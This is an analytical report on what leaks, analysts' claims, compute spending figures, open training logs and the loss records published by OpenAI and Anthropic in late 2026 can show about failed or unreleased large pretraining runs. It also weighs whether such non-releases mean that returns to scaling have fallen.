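Anthropic and Meta announced Claude 3.5 Opus, Behemoth and Mythos Preview, but companies have said nothing about other large runs. Outsiders infer that these runs took place from interviews, leaks, analysts' remarks, features of released models, and compute spending figures. Some people have concluded from such evidence that OpenAI's pretraining failed for about two years.

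### What each kind of evidence can establish

The table starts with the kinds of evidence that reveal most about whether a particular run took place.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's admission | That the run took place and did not lead to a release | Whether the stated reason is the full one, or how many other runs went the same way |
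| Named insider | What the company worked on, and how its staff judged the result | A measured result, unless the speaker gives one; current staff also have reason to sound positive |
| Anonymous leak | That someone, probably with access, gave this account at that date | Which product a codename became, or how an unfinished run turned out |
| Analyst's claim | What a well-connected outsider believes | Anything firmer, unless the analyst names a source or gives data |
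| Technical trace in a released model | Whether two products probably share a base model | Whether the developer made other runs that led to no product |
| Compute spending | The most a company could have spent on hidden runs | Whether it made any |

A second weak source adds evidence only if it is independent of the first, which outsiders can seldom check. In a July 2026 memo to clients, which it published on 7 August, SemiAnalysis said that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on a much larger model codenamed Doug. On 9 August a pseudonymous X user, ChrisGPT, wrote that Doug would be OpenAI's largest pretraining run so far, was separate from GPT-6, and might come out by November. Both claims appear in *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. ChrisGPT may have had a separate source, or may have read the memo and added to it.

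ChrisGPT also thought that GPT-6 was probably the model known as Astra, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. That correct guess makes ChrisGPT's other claims a little more believable. But the one unreleased model in the loss record that Pachocki published in November is unnamed, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it is Doug.

### SemiAnalysis's claim about OpenAI

SemiAnalysis is also the source of the main claim about OpenAI's earlier problems. In *TPUv7*, an article about hardware published on 28 November 2025, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) wrote that OpenAI's top researchers had completed no successful full-scale pretraining run since GPT-4o came out in May 2024, or at least none that led to a new "frontier" model and was "broadly deployed". They made the remark in passing while praising the Google chips that had trained Gemini 3, Google's new flagship model, and gave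 no source for it.

GPT-4.5 is an obvious difficulty, because OpenAI finished training and released it during that period. It was OpenAI's largest model, so it was certainly full-scale. Whether it succeeded depends on the standard. OpenAI's staff said it improved as much as they had projected, and Mowshowitz notes that its pretraining loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, a flagship OpenAI released more than a year later.

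The claim can therefore be true only because of the words "broadly deployed" and "frontier". OpenAI restricted access to GPT-4.5 at launch, soon moved to withdraw it, and at first wrote that it was not a frontier model. With those qualifications, the claim is about which base models OpenAI used for its main products, and it would be true even if OpenAI had attempted no large run besides GPT-4.5. gw makes the much stronger claim that there were two years of failed attempts.

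In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in SemiAnalysis's *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. In their view, post-training alone had driven the company's progress for 18 months, and OpenAI had "now fixed their pretraining problems". The timing of this claimed fix fits the loss record, in which Cotra and Denain find much faster improvement from early 2026. Kourabi and Patel added that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had gained significantly from scaling up pretraining. If so, some of those companies' large runs worked, but we can't tell from this how many others they abandoned.

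#### What OpenAI's staff have said

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, supported part of this account in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview he gave a few days after Gemini 3 came out. He said OpenAI had been "supercharging our pre-training efforts for the last half year" and "building that muscle". He was confident that the resulting models could easily compete with Gemini 3 on pretraining.

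In December 2025 The Information reported that Chen had been more direct with colleagues. He reportedly told them that, while developing a model codenamed Garlic, OpenAI had solved key problems with its pretraining and improved on its "previous best" pretrained model, the "much larger" GPT-4.5. This is the best evidence that the problems were real, although it reached the public through a leak. It also means that OpenAI regarded GPT-4.5 as its best pretrained model until late 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no large run had worked since GPT-4o.

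When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, OpenAI president Greg Brockman called it "a new base, a new pre-train" and said it drew on perhaps two years of research. Bell quotes the remark in the podcast episode *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*. The remark supports the view that OpenAI went a long time without a new base model for its flagships. But Brockman didn't mention failed runs, and two years of research could include several or none.

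OpenAI may also have neglected pretraining because reasoning looked more promising. Bob McGrew, its former head of research, argued in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that there was no wall and that 2025 would be the year of reasoning. He said a new technique often offers easy gains from more compute, more data and more efficient algorithms, so every lab would concentrate on it. On this view, a company could go 18 months without a new flagship base model even if all its pretraining runs had worked. Chen's remark about building a muscle fits neglect at least as well as it fits failed runs. His reported comments to colleagues also point to technical problems, so both probably contributed. In June 2026, Chen was still arguing in Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* that pretraining was not dead.

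No one has publicly stated how many large runs OpenAI abandoned in 2024 and 2025, how large they were, or what loss they reached. The runs can't be counted from codenames either. Press reports also mentioned a model or method called Shallotpeat, and outsiders disagree about whether Shallotpeat and Garlic became GPT-5.2 and its successors or were preparation for GPT-5.5. Someone who counted each codename and product as a separate run could easily count the same run twice.

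### Inferring a base model from a released product

华尔街见闻 points out that OpenAI has never confirmed that o1, o3 and GPT-5 share GPT-4o's base, so outsiders look for clues in the products. If they all share that base, they came from one large pretraining run; otherwise, OpenAI completed more runs than SemiAnalysis thinks.

One clue that a developer has trained a new base model is a later knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Developers usually publish the cutoff. Outsiders can also estimate it by asking the model about dated events, such as the deaths of well-known people, and finding the date after which its answers get worse.

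A change of tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, suggests a new base model. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is tied to particular tokens, so developers rarely replace the tokenizer of an existing model. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have different tokenizers, which is good evidence that they have different base models. A shared tokenizer is much weaker evidence that two models have the same base. OpenAI's 2025 open-weight models, gpt-oss, use an extended version of the GPT-4o tokenizer, even though their documentation describes pretraining on trillions of tokens of text.

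A model's speed and price are some evidence of its size, because a larger model generally needs more computation for each token. But new chips can make a large model faster, and a company can change its prices without changing the model.

OpenAI's published specifications for the GPT-5 series show how people combine these clues.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Price per million input / output tokens | Longest input and output together |
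|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 30 September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | 400,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.4 | 31 August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | 1,050,000 tokens |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | $5 / $30 | 1,050,000 tokens |

Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the knowledge cutoff moved by 11 months and the price rose by 40%, which suggests a new and somewhat larger base model. Hobbyists reached a similar conclusion after testing the models on dated events, because GPT-5.1's knowledge of each period resembled GPT-4o's, while GPT-5.2's did not. GPT-5.3-Codex has the same cutoff, price and length limit as GPT-5.2, so they probably share a base. GPT-5.4 costs more, but OpenAI may be charging for the longer inputs it accepts rather than for a different base.

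A later knowledge cutoff does not prove that a developer trained a new base model from scratch. The developer may have trained an existing one further on recent text, a step called mid-training. Mid-training can also improve a model without moving the cutoff, if the added text is no newer than the original training data.

OpenAI's loss record is a partial check on this inference, and the two don't fit well. Mowshowitz sees little change in pretraining up to GPT-5.2 and an improvement starting with GPT-5.3. The loss therefore changed little when the cutoff and price suggested a new base, and improved when they suggested an old one. The inference could still be right, because a new base can have much the same loss as the one it replaces. OpenAI also measured loss on its own code, so extra training on code could have lowered the loss of GPT-5.3 without a new base. But if outsiders can't confidently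 count the base models behind released products, these clues can't help them find runs that never led to a product.

### Compute spending as an upper limit

Accounts of spending cover even runs that produced nothing. The best-known figures for a leading company are Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's spending in 2024, based on documents that investors received that September and journalists later saw. OpenAI rented all its computing power from cloud companies at the time, so these are rental costs.

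| Use of compute at OpenAI, 2024 | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| Training | $3 billion |
| Research | $2 billion |
| Training and research together | $5 billion |
| – final runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| – everything else | about $4.5 billion |
| Serving users (inference) | $1.8 billion |

Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI divided its spending between training and research, so it adds the two. It then subtracts its estimates of what the final training runs cost for models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumes that between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. It estimates the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million.

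At that price, $4.5 billion would have bought at most 11 hidden runs the size of GPT-4.5. The true number must be far lower, because the same money also paid for all of OpenAI's experiments. Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases, and that he and Pachocki rank about 300 research projects every month or two. An equal split of $4.5 billion among 300 projects would give each $15 million, about 4% of the cost of GPT-4.5. The figure of 300 projects dates from late 2025, so this split is only illustrative, but it shows that ordinary research could have used the whole sum without a single large failure.

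The spending figures are also too rough to reveal a single hidden run. The documents list research compute at $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gave $2 billion of actual spending. If the cost was spread over three years, OpenAI spent $3 billion, and the extra billion would have paid for two and a half more runs like GPT-4.5. The figure for OpenAI's spending in the last quarter was also a projection.

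The totals for the Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied are firmer, because the companies disclosed them when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Over the periods covered, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Like OpenAI, both spent most of it on something other than final runs, which suggests that spending a large share this way is normal when developing models. OpenAI's $4.5 billion is therefore weak evidence that it had unusual trouble, though all three companies could have had failed runs.

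The upper limit has since risen. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than seven times its 2024 total. Some of that money is for serving users, and the largest runs now cost more, so the number of possible hidden runs may not have grown in proportion.

### How leaks distort the failure rate

Leaks are also a selected sample, because the press is more likely to report a flagship run in trouble than one that goes to plan. Suppose, hypothetically, that one large run in five fails, and that the press reports 60% of failures but only 5% of uneventful runs. Out of 100 runs, it would report 12 failures and 4 uneventful runs, so failures would make up 75% of the reported runs. If half of all runs failed, that share would be 92%, and most reported runs would be failures in both cases. Readers can't estimate the true failure rate from coverage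 without knowing how much more likely the press is to report a failure than an uneventful run, and nobody has measured that.

Comparing leaked failures with released models understates the failure rate. If 80 of 100 runs succeeded and were all released, but only 12 of the 20 failures leaked, an outsider would estimate a failure rate of 13% (12 of 92) instead of 20%. Counting several products built on one base model as separate successes would lower the estimate further.

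The timing of a leak also matters. During the early faults in the GPT-4.5 run, an employee could have truthfully told a reporter that the run was in serious trouble, although the team later fixed the faults. Reporters can get such stories most easily while a project is late, and few return to describe the repairs.

Reports also come in clusters. Soon after Gemini 3 came out, Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, and SemiAnalysis made its claim at about the same time. A rival's success had prompted both articles, and they may have drawn on the same few insiders, so they may not be independent evidence.

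Retelling can also turn a cost estimate into a claim about a particular failed run. The Wall Street Journal reported that a six-month Orion run could cost about half a billion dollars. In Bell's version, OpenAI reportedly spent $500 million on a first run that was a huge failure, then tried again, bringing the total to $1 billion.

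## Does a shelved or failed run show that scaling has stopped paying?

In late 2024 and early 2025, several commentators concluded from missing models that bigger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. They had few test results for Orion or Claude 3.5 Opus, so they reasoned mainly from the fact that the companies had not released them. The argument has five steps:

1. The company trained a much larger model than its last one.
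2. If the new model had been much better, the company would have released it.
3. The company did not release it.
4. So the new model was not much better.
5. So returns to scale have fallen.

In December 2024, Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI that if OpenAI or Anthropic had a dramatically better large model, "they'd release it even if it required a much higher price". OpenAI had just started selling a $200-a-month subscription, so it evidently thought some customers would pay for quality. Lee concluded that Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus were not "that amazing", which is step 4.

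The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went on to step 5 in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, written in February 2025 on the day Altman announced that Orion would come out as GPT-4.5. Marcus compared the missing GPT-5 to the dog that didn't bark in a Sherlock Holmes story, and wrote that the lesser name likely meant that "Orion never met the expectations so-called scaling laws had implied".

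### Was there a larger, finished model to release?

Marcus presumed that OpenAI had been developing GPT-5 since August 2022. But OpenAI's engineers say the GPT-4.5 run did not start until about spring 2024. For most of the time that GPT-5 seemed to be missing, OpenAI probably had no finished model of GPT-4.5's size to hold back.

Meta reportedly finished training Behemoth, but the model may have used only 1.4 to 2.8 times the compute of Meta's previous flagship. A small improvement from such a small increase is weak evidence about what ten times the compute would bring. There is stronger evidence that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, since both accounts of that model agree that it did, but nobody outside the company knows how much larger the model was than its predecessor.

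### Would a better model have been worth selling?

When Lee wrote, Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its old large model, Claude 3 Opus, and $15 for the newer, medium-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A new Opus at the old price would have had to be worth five times as much per token as Sonnet. Lee argued that some customers would pay that for a dramatic improvement, but fewer would for a moderate one.

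Scaling laws also often predict only a moderate improvement. In the example near the start of this report, ten times the compute reduces the loss only from 2.5 to 2.39. A model could follow its scaling law and still not be worth its price, so step 5 does not follow from step 4. Reaching step 5 would require evidence that the model did worse than the law predicted, not just worse than people had hoped.

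OpenAI's release of GPT-4.5 two months later is mixed evidence for Lee's premise. The company sold a large model with a moderate improvement at a very high price, so a high price alone did not rule out a release. But it soon moved to withdraw the model. By 2026, step 2 also had clear exceptions. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety, although both models were more capable than their predecessors.

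### Could the compute have earned more in post-training?

A company might also neglect large models because it has found a better use for its chips. Gavin Leech's review *AI in 2025* argues that pretraining never hit a wall, but that developers turned to something easier, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Leech estimates that post-training was then about 30 times as efficient as further pretraining, though he does not derive the figure and describes the review as subjective impressions. In a passage quoted by Willison, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy similarly wrote that reinforcement learning offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute that was originally intended for pretraining".

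This can happen even if returns to pretraining have not changed. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Suppose that multiplying either budget by ten adds 10 points to the model's score. The extra post-training costs $18 million and the extra pretraining $1.8 billion, so a sensible company expands post-training first. After two such expansions, post-training also costs $200 million, and another tenfold increase in either budget costs $1.8 billion. Post-training's advantage was therefore likely to be temporary. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at that pace for only one or two more years.

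Leech also cites Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware and argues that memory held back the largest models. A model's parameters have to fit in the fast memory of a group of closely connected chips, and in 2025 few such groups could hold a model of around four trillion parameters. That made the largest models slow and expensive to serve. It also made reinforcement learning on them impractical, because a model has to generate huge numbers of answers during that training. On this view, a company could have a good large base model but be unable to turn it into a competitive product until better hardware arrived.

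Scaling could reasonably be said to have "stopped paying" if pretraining is no longer the best use of an investor's next billion dollars, as a sceptic could argue was the case in 2025. That is a comparison between two investments, and it can reverse when the cheaper one runs out. It is not evidence of a limit to what larger models can learn. Opportunity cost also cannot explain why a finished base model would have a higher loss than its developer had forecast. The main explanation for that, other than weak returns, is an execution failure.

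### What open training logs show

Some open projects publish records of what went wrong during training. These records show that faults are common and that some look very much like diminishing returns.

#### OPT-175B and BLOOM

Meta trained OPT-175B in late 2021 to match GPT-3, which has the same number of parameters. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports at least 35 manual restarts because of hardware failures and estimates more than 70 automatic ones. The loss also diverged several times, meaning it rose and did not come back down. Each time, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They chose checkpoints where two internal measures still looked healthy, one of which was the size of the signals in the network's final layer.

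All this roughly doubled the length of the run. Lockwood, in *opt 175b*, calculates from the chips' reported speed that they were doing useful training only 52% to 59% of the time. OPT-175B's average score on 14 tasks still followed GPT-3's trend when the prompt included no worked examples, but lagged somewhat when it did. GPT-3 had already shown that a model of this size could train successfully, which was the best reason to blame the divergences on faults. If Meta had given up halfway, outsiders might have heard only that a very large run had failed.

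Before it trained BLOOM, the open research collaboration BigScience had to give up on a model with 104 billion parameters. Every attempt to train it diverged early, and adjusting the optimiser's settings did not help. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) mainly blame data with a lot of garbage in it and the use of float16, a 16-bit number format. Float16 can't represent values above about 65,000, so large intermediate results can overflow.

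For BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, the team cleaned the data, switched to a number format with a much wider range, and added a step that keeps the network's inputs at a steady scale. The loss then spiked only once and recovered within 200 steps. Because the team made all three changes together, their separate effects are unknown. But the larger model's success shows that the smaller one did not fail because of its size. The earlier work still used substantial resources. *BLOOM* (2022) estimates that the final run produced only about 37% of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, with the rest coming from intermediate runs, evaluation and other work.

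#### A fault that looked like diminishing returns

The faults in OPT and the 104-billion-parameter model were obvious because the loss shot up. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a much less obvious fault in SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. The company was training it on 384 GPUs, and for two days nothing in the logs suggested a problem. After about a trillion tokens, tests showed that SmolLM3 was doing worse than the company's older 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the same stage, even though it was larger and had better data. Its loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, but too slowly.

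Someone with only those results might have concluded that making the model larger had stopped helping. The team had tested almost every other change in advance, so they suspected the software that splits a model across several GPUs, which the older model had not needed. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the splitting, and the split version was consistently worse. This was because the software mistakenly used the same random seed on every GPU to set the parameters' starting values, so the separate parts of the model began with related values.

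The team found the bug within a day and started again, losing about a trillion of the planned 11 trillion tokens. In test runs with the corrected software, the larger models beat the smaller one, as expected. Hugging Face estimates that without the fix, it would have produced a model no better than the old one at almost twice the training cost.

Such faults may be widespread. *Plumbline* (2026), which describes a set of checks for training software, reports 32 problems that raised no error and left the loss falling. Of these, 29 were first caught by comparing each part of the training process with a trusted reference. In some cases, saving and resuming a run changed its loss by up to 3.7%, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a run with about half the compute would have a loss 3.7% higher.

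#### Larger open runs

Marin, an open project, trained a model with 32 billion parameters in 2025. The loss spiked more than it had in the project's 8-billion-parameter model, and after 80,000 steps the spikes became unmanageable. The team tried limiting the size of each update, rebuilding the optimiser's records and replacing the optimiser, but none of these stopped the spikes. They then changed the model's attention mechanism so that it rescales the values it compares. The spikes disappeared, and the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens. An earlier 70-billion-parameter trial had been stable without this change, so the instability did not come from size alone.

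In the last stage, Marin discarded about 1.07 trillion tokens of training, roughly a seventh of the total. The software had shuffled the data badly, and some test questions had leaked into the data. The training loss had suddenly shifted while the loss on held-out text had not, which suggested a change in the data rather than the model. The team repeated the stage from the start with better shuffling and cleaner mathematics data. With the same model size and number of tokens, the average score across 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2, and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 29 to 43.

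*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, has the most detailed log of a big run. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. The team rolled that model back 40 times to a checkpoint before the latest one. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 1% of the run.

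At one point the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Each time the engineers resumed from the latest checkpoint, the loss spiked again at almost the same step. When they restarted from 3,500 steps earlier, the model trained past that point normally, so it had not reached a limit there. In the first phase of the run, 69% of the spikes happened in training that the team later discarded, so the history of the final model alone would make the run look much smoother than it was.

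Instability may become more common as models grow. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) reports prominent spikes in a model with 546 billion parameters, milder ones at 65 billion, and no such divergence at 30 or 7 billion. It attributes the spikes to Adam, the standard optimiser. If instability does increase with size, larger runs could fail more often even if the successful ones improve as much as ever. But larger models are not always less stable. In *K2-Horizon*, the 7-billion-parameter model needed over three times as many rollbacks as the 32-billion one. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens without a single spike. Its developer used the Muon optimiser instead of Adam, although Muon had not fixed Marin's run.

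Companies have also become better at handling hardware failures. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that spent 95% to 97% of its time on effective training, even though hardware caused most of its interruptions. The OPT-175B run, on about 1,000 GPUs, spent little more than half of its time on effective training, though the two figures may define lost time differently.

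### How to tell a fault from a limit

The table compares what one would expect to see when a large run has disappointed.

| Evidence | If a fault was to blame | If returns to scale have fallen |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss compared with a forecast from smaller runs | Higher than forecast | Higher than forecast |
| Small models trained with and without the suspected fault | The faulty version does worse | No difference |
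| The same run repeated after a fix | Loss falls to the forecast | Loss stays above the forecast |
| Later runs of the same size | Some match the forecast | They keep falling short |

Comparing the loss with a forecast can't separate the two causes, but it shows whether there is a shortfall to explain. If the loss matched the forecast and the product still disappointed, the reason must lie in post-training, cost or people's expectations. A forecast is most convincing when the developer publishes it before the run. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the project predicted a loss of 2.252 and then achieved a slightly lower one. This is good evidence that returns held up at 10²³ FLOP, but GPT-4.5 used about 4,000 times as much training compute, according to *AI in 2025*.

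Repeating the run is the most direct test, but few companies would pay to train a failed flagship twice. The public is more likely to learn of a later success by any developer. Such a success shows that scaling can still improve models, but not that the earlier run would have worked after a fix, because the later team probably had better methods too.

Any disappointing run could be blamed on a bug that nobody has found, so this explanation deserves much more weight when a team can name the fault and show what happens without it, as Hugging Face and Marin did. No such evidence is public for the commercial runs. SemiAnalysis named several plausible faults in Behemoth, but Meta started a new model and did not publish a test of that diagnosis. OpenAI did not publish the projections that its staff said GPT-4.5 had matched. No forecast or loss figure is public for Claude 3.5 Opus.

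### How much one missing model should change our minds

Bayes's theorem gives a way to measure how strong the evidence from a non-release is. Let p be the probability that a company would not release its large model if returns to scale were weak, and q the probability that it would not release it if returns were strong. For someone who began with even odds, the probability of weak returns after a non-release is

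p / (p + q)

If p is 80%, the answer depends heavily on q, as the table shows. The figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either probability.

| Chance of non-release if returns are strong (q) | Probability of weak returns after one non-release | After three independent non-releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 62% | 80% |

Lee in effect assumes that q is low, but ordinary assumptions can put it at 50%. If one large run in five fails because of faults, and the company holds back three in eight of the good models because of cost, chip shortages or safety, then q is 20% + 80% × 37.5% = 50%. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who started with a 20% chance of weak returns, perhaps because scaling laws had held over such a wide range, would raise it only to 29%.

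Lee pointed out that Bloomberg and The Information had reported disappointing results at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that Google had not released a new model of its largest size since Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Three non-releases would be much stronger evidence of weak returns from scaling than one if they would have had unrelated causes even when returns were strong. A bug in one company's software would not affect the others, but a shortage of suitable chips or larger gains from post-training could affect them all at once.

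Suppose there is a 30% chance of an industry-wide problem that keeps every large model off the market, and that p and q are still 80% and 50% for each company overall. Three non-releases then raise the probability of weak returns to only 64%, compared with 62% after one. In 2024 the companies had a good deal in common. They were all turning to reasoning methods, they drew on much of the same public text, and their smaller models were improving quickly. Google had its own chips and training software, though, so its difficulties were less likely to have the same technical cause as the others'. The evidence for weak returns would have been stronger if companies with different hardware and data had each reported training losses above forecast, at different times and through different sources.

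Releases have to count as evidence too. If a run has an 80% chance of going unreleased when returns are weak and a 50% chance when they are strong, a release is two and a half times as likely when returns are strong. Two independent non-releases and one release would then raise the probability that returns are weak only from 50% to 51%. Orion counted as a non-release when Lee was writing and as a release two months later.

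### The 2024 argument and the models of 2026

Lee's narrow conclusion has held up well. GPT-4.5 was a moderate improvement when it came out, and nothing published since suggests that Claude 3.5 Opus was a breakthrough. Marcus was probably right that OpenAI had hoped to call Orion GPT-5, and he correctly expected the company to rely more on letting models reason longer before answering. His claim that Orion fell short of the scaling laws is much weaker, because OpenAI's staff said the opposite and he had no loss figures to support it.

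The broader conclusion, that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains, looks wrong. OpenAI built GPT-5.5 on a newly pretrained base, and its pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than before. Claude Mythos Preview also scored far higher than Anthropic's previous best model. These results fit the view that the problems of 2024 and 2025 were temporary. Leech had predicted that the balance could soon shift back towards pretraining, as reinforcement learning became less efficient and better hardware for serving large models arrived.

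They do not show that hardware was the cause, or that each tenfold increase in compute brought as much as it used to. The companies have not published these models' training compute, and they improved their data and methods at the same time. Concluding from a few impressive releases that large runs now usually succeed would also repeat the 2024 mistake in reverse, because failed runs from 2026 may be just as hard to see.

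## What the internal loss records published in late 2026 add

In 2025, outsiders could not tell from released products whether larger pretraining runs were still lowering the loss. OpenAI and Anthropic partly answered that question in late 2026, when each published the pretraining losses of a series of its models, including unreleased ones. Shortly before, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had studied Anthropic's progress from inside the company.

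### OpenAI's record

The record Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 gives each base model's loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The table combines values from two Chinese news reports, 杨's *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
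|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

Apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models had similar losses from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz puts GPT-5.5, from spring 2026, at about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Most of the improvement since GPT-4 therefore came after GPT-5.5, within a few months.

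Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The multiple depends on how one fits the trend, and METR now gives a range of about 4 to 10, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The fit leaves out the internal model, whose loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap is about two months of progress at the new rate, or 16 months at the old one.

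Test scores did not speed up in the same way. In a note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, METR points out that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor its own index has a break in early 2026. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason before answering. OpenAI's models improved at this in 2024 and 2025 while their loss stayed flat, so scores kept rising. If that kind of progress then slowed as the loss began to fall, scores could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews notes less thoroughly than reports.

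#### GPT-4.5 and the flat years

In the loss records, GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o, although many people called it disappointing. No later OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2 seems to have matched it. At the rate of 0.022 a year, its lead over GPT-4o was equal to about 15 months of progress, and OpenAI released it only nine months after GPT-4o. The larger run therefore improved the base model, but it is unknown whether the improvement was as large as OpenAI had forecast, because the forecast is still private.

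GPT-4.5 also shows how much can depend on one release decision. If OpenAI had shelved it, the losses of its released models would have been almost flat from March 2023 to the end of 2025. Pretraining would have seemed to stop improving for nearly three years, even though OpenAI had a better base model for much of that time. It built its main products on other models, which were cheaper to run. The flat stretch reflects which models OpenAI chose to develop into products, so it is poor evidence about what larger runs could do.

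The chart also has more points than there were pretraining runs. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, and o3's is only 0.002 lower, which supports SemiAnalysis's claim that all three share a base model. If they do, three of the 13 models came from a single large run.

Apart from the internal model, all the models that commentators identify on the chart are released products. None is a run that OpenAI is known to have abandoned, such as Arrakis. The record therefore adds missing losses for released models and for one that may be released later, but it provides no evidence of how often large runs fail.

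### Stored progress as an explanation for the fall

gw's account of two years of failed runs would explain both the flat years and the steep fall. On this view, OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods in the meantime, and GPT-5.5 put them all into practice at once around March 2026. OpenAI also had far more computing power than its earlier base models had used, so it could then scale up several times in quick succession. gw estimates that five to six months passed between GPT-5.5 and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, so there was time for another one.

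The dates fit, and leaked remarks by OpenAI's research chief suggest that the pretraining problems were real. But nobody has documented the series of failures, and GPT-4.5 is an exception, because it lowered the loss in the middle of the supposed two years.

GPT-5.5 only matched GPT-4.5's loss, which is surprising if it contained two years of stored research. The reason is probably that GPT-5.5 is a much smaller model, judging by its price per output token, which is one-fifth of GPT-4.5's. Matching the old loss at a fraction of the size would be a large advance, and applying the same methods to a bigger model could have produced the steep fall in loss that followed.

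By a rough calculation, the drop in loss from GPT-4.5 to the internal model is larger than the usual growth in compute would explain, even with much better methods. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute and owed its whole improvement to that, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the loss by 0.876/0.91, or about 0.963. At that rate, going from 0.876 to the internal model's 0.732 would take another 4.7 tenfold increases, or about 50,000 times GPT-4.5's compute. Rounding in GPT-4's loss could change this estimate several-fold, and it would be higher if there is a floor below which the loss can't fall. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which gives a factor of only 17 over the 21 months between the two models. If better methods also made compute ten times as effective each year, the combined factor would still be just under 1,000.

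So the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is a bad guide to what happened in 2026. Flaws in OpenAI's methods may have kept GPT-4.5 from getting the full benefit of its compute, which would fit gw's account. OpenAI's staff said the model matched their projections, but projections based on smaller runs with the same flaws would also have underestimated what the compute could achieve. Alternatively, OpenAI's methods may have improved unusually fast in 2026, or the company may have trained its newer models on much more code, which would lower their loss on a code test.

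OpenAI could test gw's account with data it probably already has, by publishing the losses of any large runs from 2024 and 2025 that led to no product, alongside the forecasts for those runs. If gw is right, several such runs exist and their losses were well above forecast. OpenAI could also train small models with its methods from successive years, using the same compute each time. Steady improvement through 2024 and 2025 would mean that OpenAI had good ideas it was not using in its large models. If nearly all the improvement dates from 2026, it had few such ideas.

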